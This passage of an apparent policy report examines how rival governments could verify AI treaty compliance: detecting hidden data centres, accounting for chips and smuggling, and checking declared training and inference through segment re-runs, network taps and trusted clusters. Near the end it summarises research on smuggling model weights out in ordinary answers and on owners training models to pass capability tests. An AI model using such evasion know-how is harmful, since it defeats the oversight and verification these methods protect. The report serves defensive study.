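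An accusation under a treaty would need evidence that the accused state could examine. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating power but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. Two governments would have to agree in advance on how to read them, or each would dispute the other's count of the cooling fans.

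Infrared images add evidence about temperature. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre in use may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly. But neither kind of image distinguishes AI chips from ordinary servers. More than 80 per cent of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a satellite search that found every data centre in a country would mostly find ones that do other work.

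### How detection fails as sites get smaller

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make the most detailed public attempt to find the size at which each detection method stops working. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into a building of 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. This pattern is consistent with the results of a program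 Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below 10 MW.

Electricity records also help, because a data centre draws almost the same power at three in the morning as at noon, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. A utility would notice this pattern at a 10 MW data centre, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines show it too, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and that estimate probably misses many Chinese ones. A 100 kW data centre would be harder to pick out, because the United States alone has millions of customers of similar size.

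These methods also require different amounts of access. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, separate methods that a state can use with little or no help from its rival from those that need the rival's approval. Satellites need no approval. Aircraft need permission to fly over the country, and electricity records need help from the company that supplies the power. For a site that nobody is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten rate the three like this:

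| Method | Access needed | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to overfly | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | Help from the utility | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

If the owner is hiding the site, all three methods are expected to work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail at 10,000 and below. Human sources and business records don't depend on what the building looks like, but a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. Intercepted communications are unlikely to help much, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but aren't practical for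 searching a whole country.

In *Is a pause enforceable*, a short summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause in AI development seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure is for sites that nobody is hiding. If the United States or China built an undeclared data centre to break a treaty, it would certainly try to hide it, so the relevant finding is their second one, that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. This may be too pessimistic, because they used only public research, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources. They also admit that the 10,000 threshold for enforceability rests on a single analysis.

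A copy of New Carlisle would be very hard to keep secret. A determined state might hide a site an eighth as large for some time, but it couldn't be confident of succeeding. It could probably hide a site with a few thousand chips.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer to look for the chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much equipment. Few companies can make that equipment. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier who knew how many chips these companies had produced, and where each one went, would not have to search every warehouse in China or the United States.

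Koopmanschap and Barten try a rough version of this accounting with figures from Epoch AI:

20.2 million produced − 15.7 million traced to an owner = 4.5 million not traced

Of the remainder, 1.12 million belong to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace much of this too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. The paper uses that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

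The last step in this estimate, from 4.5 million to one million, is a judgment. The result is also not very reassuring, because a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. They would draw about 1,300 MW, more than the largest known site, so a single hidden cluster of that size is implausible. But the 130 MW site described above could power a tenth of them.

A small error in the total could also double the estimate of what is unaccounted for. If the true number were 5 per cent higher than 20.2 million, another million would be missing. UNSCOM had the same difficulty with Iraq's growth medium.

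Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the 20.2 million figure as computing power sold through 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as a number of chips. A newer chip can count as several H100s, so the missing million may be a few hundred thousand physical chips, which are easier to move and store. The figure also excludes chips sold in 2026.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. By the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had mapped sites with 5.2 million operational H100-equivalents, or 26 per cent of the total, though Koopmanschap and Barten put the share at 15 per cent. Most of the other chips belong to known companies, and many are presumably in sites too small or too ordinary for Epoch AI to have looked for. An inspector would still need each company to say where its chips are. The accounting also assumes that the owner isn't helping to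 break the agreement. A government that wanted a secret cluster could order a well-known company to supply one, and every chip in it would still count as traced.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese factories

For an American verifier, the 1.12 million H100-equivalents in China are the most important part of the remainder. If China joined an agreement and declared 1 million, the gap of 120,000 would be enough to equip a hidden site of the size in question. But if the American estimate could be off by 11 per cent in either direction, China's declaration might be honest.

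There are good reasons to expect errors of at least that size. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which gives buyers a reason to get them through other countries using false papers. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, reviews two recent prosecutions. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China by similar routes. In both cases, investigators reconstructed the shipments from transport and payment records months or years later.

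About $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, according to an estimate in the same paper. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is some 33,000 chips. A year at that rate would supply more than 130,000, enough for one large hidden site if a single buyer collected them. Smugglers seem to serve many customers, so most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use. But outsiders can't be sure, and a chip that a Malaysian company bought on paper may be counted under the wrong country. The Earthmade indictment also covers RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

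Chinese chip production is a separate source of uncertainty. Records from TSMC and Nvidia don't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. Outsiders have to estimate how many silicon wafers a Chinese factory processes and what share of the chips on them work, and the company has no reason to disclose either figure. If Chinese factories had made 300,000 more H100-equivalents than outsiders believed, the estimated total would be too low by that amount, and the subtraction would not reveal the error.

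Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by visiting the factories. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews at chip plants, and they think a completely secret chip industry would be very hard to build. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that no covert factory could make frontier AI chips today. A known factory that makes more chips than it reports is a more likely problem. Inspecting such a factory in China would also expose manufacturing methods that China has spent heavily to develop under American sanctions, and China could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted to see them for other purposes.

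Records of future chips would be more reliable than records of old ones. If both governments tracked every new chip from the factory, the number of unaccounted-for chips would stop growing, and those chips would matter less as they aged. Chips that report their own location could help if nobody can tamper with them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that such checks only detect violations, and somebody still has to investigate and act.

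### People who know

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers, chip suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom could reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three soonest, because they need no new technology.

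The chance that an insider exposes a hidden site depends heavily on how many people know its purpose. As an invented example, suppose that each person who knows has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of telling the other side. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one talks is about 39 per cent in a year and 63 per cent in two. If only 100 know, it is about 5 per cent in a year. This is why governments divide secret projects into parts, so that an electrician at a hidden site, for example, may think he is wiring a bank's server room.

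The Soviet case suggests that witnesses may come forward too late. Pasechnik defected sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded, although the network employed thousands of people. A training run lasts weeks or months. Witnesses would have more time to come forward while the site was being built, but the model might exist by the time a government had questioned and believed them.

Researchers may be easier to watch than the people who build data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip production. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Watching researchers would work better for detecting a new project than one inside a company where they already work together.

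An agreement could give inspectors the right to question staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Inspectors would check the answers for inconsistencies, since no machine can reliably detect lies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that American intelligence agencies require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests screen people reliably. According to the same paper, AI research will probably be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace.

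A whistleblower would also need protection from the government that ordered the secret run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, suggests that national leaders present reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. That might help when a company hides chips from its own government, but a leader who is hiding chips himself has no reason to make that appeal sincerely. A Chinese engineer who contacted American inspectors, or an American who contacted Chinese ones, could expect espionage charges. An international body with a secure way to receive reports would make the decision to report a little easier, though the engineer would still have to leave the country to be safe.

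### Under the sea

Some proposals for AI treaties have raised the possibility of data centres on the seabed. Companies have tried the idea, mainly because seawater provides cheap cooling. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney for two years, and less than 1 per cent of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. It ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater modules off Hainan.

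*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could carry out a secret training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable but that maintenance would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians can replace a cable on land, but not in a sealed capsule on the seabed. A rich state could install large amounts of spare equipment, but this would be expensive and the run would lose time.

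Heat from a working underwater data centre would probably disperse before reaching the surface in most coastal waters. Sound travels further but is hard to attribute, since ships and wind farms make noise at similar frequencies. Construction is much easier to notice, because few shipyards can build the vessels and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Ships would also have to return repeatedly for repairs, which could reveal the site.

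They conclude that the seabed is an unlikely place for a secret training run because they think a state could more easily hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Wherever the site is, a large training run needs maintenance technicians on hand throughout, which helps verifiers because each technician is a possible witness.

### Splitting the run, shrinking it and running the result for longer

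These methods all work best against a single large site, but a state may not need one. In distributed training, several data centres train the same model and exchange results over a network. Google trained early versions of its Gemini model in more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, enough for 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellite images to detect reliably. They think a state set on cheating would use this arrangement even if it cost 30 per cent more.

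Splitting the run across sites also gives the other side more chances to discover part of it. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 88 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent. But inspectors who found one site would still have to show that its 5,000 chips were part of a larger training run.

Barnett lists several ways to counter distributed training. An agreement could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train large models on them. Internet providers could look for regular heavy traffic between sites, though a capable state might disguise it. Governments could also lower the size at which a cluster has to accept monitoring. That would address the problem most directly, but Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide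 draw more than 1 MW. Most have nothing to do with AI, and their owners would all have reason to object. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, lowering the threshold raises the minimum access needed to catch a cheater without raising the maximum that a state can safely grant.

More efficient algorithms are a harder problem because they reduce the number of chips that a forbidden run needs. According to Barnett, estimates of the improvement range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At the low end, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 to train in the same time two years from now, and fewer than 10,000 soon after. At the high end, the number would fall below 10,000 in about seven months.

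Better chips reduce the power needed even further. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If algorithms and chips both keep improving at these rates, a run that needs 130 MW now would need less than 6 MW in two years. China's power needs would fall more slowly if export controls kept it from buying the newest chips, but it would still benefit from better algorithms, since much of the research is public.

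Whether this ruins an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. More efficient algorithms help everyone who has them, so a state with many chips keeps its advantage over a state with few. If the two governments only want to stop each other from pulling far ahead, they can concentrate on the largest clusters. But if they want to prevent a particular dangerous ability from existing, the amount of computing they have to watch for falls every year. Barnett proposes also restricting the research and interviewing researchers about their work. That means monitoring what people think about, which is more intrusive and harder to verify than counting machines.

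The last problem is computation after training. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and some models give better answers when they run for longer. A state could therefore train a permitted model in the open, then make it more capable elsewhere by running it for longer. Barnett replies that a dangerous amount of extra computation might need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching, though he doesn't claim this will always be so. He mainly advises preventing the training of dangerous models, because nobody could prove afterwards that every copy had been deleted.

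Barnett and Scher and Thiergart conclude from this that governments should start tracking chips before they need to. Barnett's institute wants strict limits on AI and so has a reason to stress urgency, but the current concentration of chips supports his conclusion. Most computing power is still in large data centres and most new chips still come from a few factories, so a count that started now would face fewer unknowns than one that started after a crisis.

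### Known buildings with unknown contents

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that a state could also keep undeclared chips inside a declared data centre. With an error of a factor of two, estimates from satellite images could not show whether a declared 130 MW site held 100,000 H100s or 150,000. Inspectors would have to go in and count the chips, or measure the power the site uses and compare it with what the declared chips should need.

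Military sites are a more serious difficulty. Both sides may know that a building contains computers, yet its owner refuses to let anyone in. Barnett expects this to be a problem even for a state that is following the rules. The United States and China would each have to decide whether to move AI chips out of these sites or leave them there and accept the suspicion. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

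## Checking what a declared data centre has computed

Inspectors who have counted the chips in a known data centre can calculate how much computing it could have done, but not what it computed. Suppose the owner says that 70 per cent of the chips were used all year to answer customers' questions and that the rest were used to train a model below an agreed limit. The simplest check would be for an inspector to read the code, the training data and the finished model, but no company or government would expose those secrets. An acceptable method has to test the owner's statement while revealing little more to the inspector than whether it is true.

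### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues write that an inspector would have to confirm both that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Each claim can fail in two ways. An owner might lie about a declared job, or describe it honestly and hope nobody notices that its data includes forbidden biological sequences. Undeclared work might run on chips that inspectors know about or on chips they don't. A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever of these is hardest to detect, so even a very good check on training records adds little if chips are easy to hide.

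Their scheme covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Its six layers of verification include the three human sources discussed in the previous section:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Functions built into AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Researchers have repeatedly broken similar security features |
| Network taps | Devices record traffic between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
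| Power and other sensors | Sensors help estimate total computation, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared jobs | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare what staff tell them with the declaration | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence themselves | Other countries can't easily check it |

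Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and that using several together would provide backup if one failed. They call the layers "largely independent", but this slightly overstates the independence of the taps and the sensors. Both would rely on trusted chips to analyse the data they collect, so a flaw in those chips could undermine both layers.

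### A computer that both sides guard

The trusted chips could sit in a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help protect. The inspecting side supplies, secures and operates the machines so that it can believe the results. The owner's side controls the room around them to keep its secrets from leaking. It limits outside connections, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and may line the walls with metal to block radio signals. The owner can then load a secret model into the cluster, and only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out.

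A pass-or-fail result contains one bit of information. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so an inspector could not copy it by collecting these results.

The inspecting side could also use the same room to test a finished model for dangerous abilities without seeing its parameters. The owner would not see the test questions, because it might then train the model to give harmless answers. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted something similar with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot used Confidential Computing, a feature of some commercial chips that keeps data private while the chip processes it. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

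Inspectors would also have to know that they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the code and parameters under test are the ones the owner trained or deployed. They add that the science of testing models is still young, so even a secure test of the right model may not measure what the governments care about.

Someone also has to decide what to ask. A fixed program reveals the least about the owner's secrets, but its designers must foresee every problem. A human inspector can follow up on an odd result, but learns more of those secrets by doing so. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI auditor might eventually investigate odd results and then have its memory wiped, though both governments would first have to trust the auditor.

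Even choosing the chips for repeating a data centre's work would be difficult for the United States and China. American inspectors at a site that uses Huawei chips could repeat its work on other Huawei chips, but those might contain hidden functions. They could instead ask the owner to convert its programs for American chips, but these would give slightly different numbers. Chinese inspectors at an American site would want a cluster of advanced Nvidia chips under their own control, which would conflict with American export controls.

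### Recording the traffic between chips

Thousands of chips can train one model only if they exchange data constantly. A network tap copies some of this traffic, and Baker and colleagues describe two places to put one. A tap between individual chips would capture the most data, but these connections carry terabytes per second, and manufacturers build some of them into the same component as the chip, so adding a tap would mean redesigning that hardware. A tap between servers is easier to build because the connections are slower and more standardised, but it misses data sent between chips in the same server.

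A connection between servers may carry 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would keep random samples. Before installation, both sides would examine the design and take some of the devices apart, the owner to look for hidden transmitters and the inspector to look for signs of tampering.

The samples would include data and some of the instructions that tell the chips what to calculate. Inside trusted equipment, the inspector's software would repeat some of these instructions to check that they do what they should. It would then compare the samples with the program the owner declared. Baker and colleagues call this comparison an unsolved problem. The declared program might be a few thousand lines that a person can read, while the tap collects fragments of low-level instructions and long strings of numbers. Encryption makes the comparison harder,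 because the owner would have to share its keys with the trusted equipment.

As another test, a tap that can also send data can fill most of the cluster's memory with random numbers and then request them back. If the cluster returns them all, it had little room at that moment for an undeclared model.

Scher and Thiergart propose a cruder measure that doesn't require anyone to interpret the traffic. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text answers could still reach customers, but the groups could not exchange the much larger updates that a big training run needs. Inspectors would need to visit and watch the cables, but not see any code. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this lowers the access that verification requires. However, the owner could no longer use those chips for large training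 runs, even ones that the agreement permits.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Sensors would measure a data centre from outside the chips, mainly through the electricity they use. Baker and colleagues want to combine these measurements with "compute accounting", which resembles UNSCOM's stocktaking of Iraqi growth medium. The inspector finds out how many hours the chips were running and subtracts the hours that the declared jobs should have taken:

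chip-hours a job needs = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip per hour × share of capacity used)

An owner who runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days has 72 million chip-hours to account for. Suppose the owner declares jobs totalling 10²⁶ FLOP, and the inspector has confirmed that they are genuine. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of capacity, the jobs took about 69 million chip-hours, which is nearly all of them. At 50 per cent, the jobs took only about 56 million, and the other 16 million would be enough for an undeclared run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

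The inspector has to know how efficiently the owner's engineers use their chips, because assuming 50 per cent will lead to accusing an honest owner who manages only 40, while assuming 40 will mean missing a lot of spare computing power held by a more skilled owner. Baker and colleagues suggest helping less efficient owners reach the assumed level, perhaps with compensation. Between the United States and China, that would mean one country teaching its rival to use AI chips more efficiently.

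An electricity meter can show that a chip was busy, but watts do not convert simply into operations. A chip's power use depends on the kind of arithmetic it does, how often it fetches data from memory, and its temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 or 2 per cent with the time of day. Training programs also often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing and retrieving the result, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires.

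Sensors might be more useful if they recorded how power use rises and falls. The trusted cluster could run a sample of a declared job, and the inspector could check whether the data centre's chips had shown the same pattern. Researchers would still have to find out whether a determined owner could fake the pattern.

More sensors give better estimates. A few meters could cover a whole building, but they would also pick up the cooling and the ordinary processors. Putting a sensor on every AI chip would mean making and installing millions. Baker and colleagues conclude that this kind of measurement suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small undeclared share. That share may have to be very small, because one forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 8 per cent of this site's annual capacity, and the uncertainty about efficiency alone came to 23 per cent.

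### Repeating parts of a training run

Compute accounting works only if the declared jobs took place. An inspector can't confirm a training run by repeating it and comparing the finished models. Training starts from random numbers, and two runs of the same job that start from different numbers end with different parameters that work equally well. Repeating the whole run would also take as much computing as the original.

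A short stretch of training is different. From the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, it should lead to almost the same result. That makes the following procedure possible:

1. During the run, the owner saves the state of the model at regular intervals. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and the training between two checkpoints is a segment.
2. The owner calculates a hash of each checkpoint and of the data used in each segment, and gives the hashes to the inspector. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The owner is now committed to one version of the record without having revealed it.
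3. Once the inspector has all the hashes, a random method that neither side can predict picks some segments.
4. The owner loads the checkpoints, data and code for those segments into the trusted cluster, which recalculates the hashes to make sure that the files are the original ones.
5. The cluster repeats the training in each segment and measures how far its result is from the checkpoint that the owner saved.

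Inspectors should also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the finished model. They need only the hashes for that.

If a share *s* of the segments is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least:

1 − (1 − s)^k

As with repeated inspection visits, the chance that every check misses shrinks quickly:

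| Share of segments that is false | 10 checked | 29 checked | 100 checked | Checks needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10% | 25% | 63% | 299 |
| 10 per cent | 65% | 95% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 30 per cent | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run, so the method remains practical for very large runs. It is much less likely to detect a small change. If one segment in a thousand is false, 29 checks have a 2.9 per cent chance of finding a false one. A short period of extra training on dangerous data might be about that size.

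Repeating 29 segments takes far less computation than the original run, but still a lot. If the owner divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 1,000 segments, 29 of them come to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about 84 days. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments cuts that to just over eight days, but the owner then has to save ten times as many checkpoints.

### From proof of learning to the experiments of 2026

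In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed re-running random segments of training, which they called "proof of learning", and in 2023 Yonadav Shavit took up the idea for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Baker and colleagues credit a second step to Choi and colleagues (2023), whose work on "proof of training data" separated two requirements for a record. It should be faithful, meaning that repeating the declared work gives the declared result, and unique, meaning that nobody could practically have produced it without doing the work.

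Repeating segments tests only the first requirement. For the second, Choi and colleagues added restrictions that make a false record harder to construct. The run must start from verifiably random numbers and use its data in a verifiably random order. An inspector can also test whether each checkpoint has "memorised" the data it saw most recently, as a model in training normally does. Experiments by Choi and colleagues supported some of these restrictions, but Baker and colleagues describe the testing so far as limited. Random order also doesn't suit training on data that the model generates as it goes along, because that data doesn't exist when the run starts.

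Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested repeating segments of training as a way to detect scientific fraud. They used three small networks. One sorted records from particle physics, one told cats from dogs, and one reproduced handwritten digits. They trained honest versions, versions with deliberately corrupted data or calculations, and versions with partly invented records, then checked ten segments of each.

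Their method rejected every run with corrupted data or calculations. It also caught every run in which half the record was invented, and missed between 2 and 4 per cent of those in which 30 per cent was invented. When only 10 per cent was invented, between 31 and 47 per cent of the false runs passed. The formula predicts at most 35 per cent, and the researchers traced most of the excess to unlucky draws.

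They also tried to detect fraud without repeating any of the training, using statistics that the trainer reported about each step. These statistics could not distinguish invented records from honest ones, because a forger can copy them from real training. A treaty that required owners to provide only summaries of their training runs would have the same weakness.

Repeating the ten segments took less than a second and a half. The whole procedure still required 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing of one complete training run, mainly because the verifier first trained its own model for comparison. A government could not afford that for the largest models. Inspectors would have to find a cheaper way to decide how much two results can differ for innocent reasons.

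Such differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of any number. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. If it then adds another 4, it still has 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they work on many parts of a sum at once and don't always combine them in the same order. In training, each small difference affects the next step.

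Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by repeating segments of their own honest run, finding the largest difference, and allowing differences up to ten times as large. The procedure rejected no honest runs for two of the networks. The network that sorted cats from dogs was less predictable, and the procedure wrongly rejected 4.4 per cent of its honest runs. At that rate, an owner who truthfully declared a hundred training runs could expect four or five false accusations. Inspectors would therefore have to check more segments before calling a mismatch a violation.

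The largest of these networks had about 500,000 parameters, and xTrimoPGLM, the Chinese protein model, has 200,000 times as many. A model of that size trains on hundreds of chips. A smaller trusted cluster would have to divide the work differently, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test records forged to pass a check that repeats the training. They note that other researchers have found ways to beat the original proof of learning with less computation than honest training takes.

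### Checking the answers a model gives

Many chips in a declared data centre will run finished models for customers. To check this, the owner could keep a log of questions and answers, and the trusted cluster could rerun a random sample. The log would contain customers' private questions, so it would need as much protection as the model.

Repeating a chatbot's computation should reproduce its answer, even though chatbots choose their words partly at random. The randomness comes from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, question and seed should get the same answer. Rounding makes this slightly less reliable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which other researchers put one question to a Qwen model 1,000 times, with the random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. When the model gives two words almost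 equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one it picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by checking one token at a time. The verifier takes the provider's answer as given and calculates, at each point, which token the model should have chosen next. The model gives every possible token a score, the seed adds a random amount to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The verifier then works out:

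difference = total for the verifier's token − total for the provider's token

The difference is zero if both chose the same token, and small if rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens. A large difference suggests that the provider used another model or other settings. One token proves little, so the verifier averages the difference over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the result with the average from machines known to run the declared model and settings.

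Tests of this method covered two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The most useful test used a compressed copy of the same model, which stores its numbers less precisely and is cheaper to run. At a setting that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest samples, the method distinguished this copy from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. An owner who secretly replaced the declared model with a very different one should be easier to catch.

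Results were weaker when the researchers pooled honest runs from different kinds of hardware. With the 30-billion-parameter model, variation between two generations of Nvidia chips hid the smallest changes they tested, including a slight increase in randomness. They could detect these changes when the provider and verifier used the same equipment. American and Chinese chips probably differ more than two generations of Nvidia chips do, though the experiment didn't include Chinese chips.

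The provider does no extra computation in this scheme. The verifier can process a finished answer all at once instead of one token after another, which is typically three to five times as efficient. Repeating 1 per cent of a data centre's answers would therefore take about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the computation used to produce all of them. A zero-knowledge proof would let an owner prove a calculation mathematically without revealing the model, but it takes far more computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds for each token of a 7-billion-parameter model, so a proof for 300 tokens would take nine days.

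In another variant, the provider saves a compressed sample of the model's internal calculations. In testing, this variant detected the compressed copy of the model after two tokens. But it shows only that the declared model could have processed the text. Someone might have produced the text another way and run it through the model afterwards. Inspectors who want to know what the chips were doing at the time need the slower method.

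In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to theft. Someone who controls a company's servers could smuggle out a model by hiding pieces of it in ordinary answers. They estimate that checking the answers on a separate server would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. An agreement could use these checks too. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model inside one closely monitored data centre to track everything it does, but this fails if copies can leak out.

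Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a daily check wrongly flags an honest owner 1 per cent of the time, the owner has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a method, tested on four models, that adds up weak evidence across many answers. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee depends on honest traffic continuing to behave as it did during calibration, and new chips or software might change that.

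### How close any of this is to use

Baker and colleagues judge that states could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They believe the problems can be solved, and they outline a plausible solution to each one they found. However, their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and the solutions would still have to be turned into equipment that can withstand attack by a foreign intelligence service.

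The experiments on training and inference have advanced one part of the scheme, repeating declared work. In each, the verifier was an ordinary research team with full access to the model. Two rival governments would also need the trusted cluster, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", and a way to account for chip-hours that no declared job explains. Baker and colleagues report that most of the specific research problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work, whereas the Abilene data centre alone will cost thousands of times as much.

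Scher and Thiergart expect most methods to need years of development, but they point out that more access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can't interpret the traffic between chips could live at the site and read the code. This would work sooner, but the owner would have to reveal what the trusted cluster is supposed to protect.

### What a true record leaves open

Suppose the equipment exists and a biology institute's declaration passes every check. The inspector would then know that the institute trained a protein model on a certain date, with a certain program, on data that included coronavirus sequences. A team designing a vaccine and a team designing a weapon might both produce this record. The Biological Weapons Convention depends on the purpose of the work, which the inspector can't determine from the code. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that compliance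 with a technical rule can be fully verified even when the rule misses the aim behind it.

The record would be much more useful for a rule about the data itself. If two governments agreed that nobody may train on the sequences of certain viruses, a trusted cluster could search the institute's data for those sequences without showing the inspector anything else. Repeating segments would also help show that the declared data was complete. If the institute had left some data out, repeating the segments that used it would not lead to the saved checkpoints, but the inspector would have to draw one of those segments to detect the omission.

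Most biological models would also be too small for a scheme that covers thousands of chips working for months.

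## AI chips that report their location and use

Power meters and network taps observe AI chips from outside, so inspectors have to infer what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues also consider having the chips record their own computations. This could leave the smallest margin of error, because all the code and data pass through the chips. Some AI chips already contain the basic parts for this, because Confidential Computing depends on them.

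### Keys, start-up checks and signed statements

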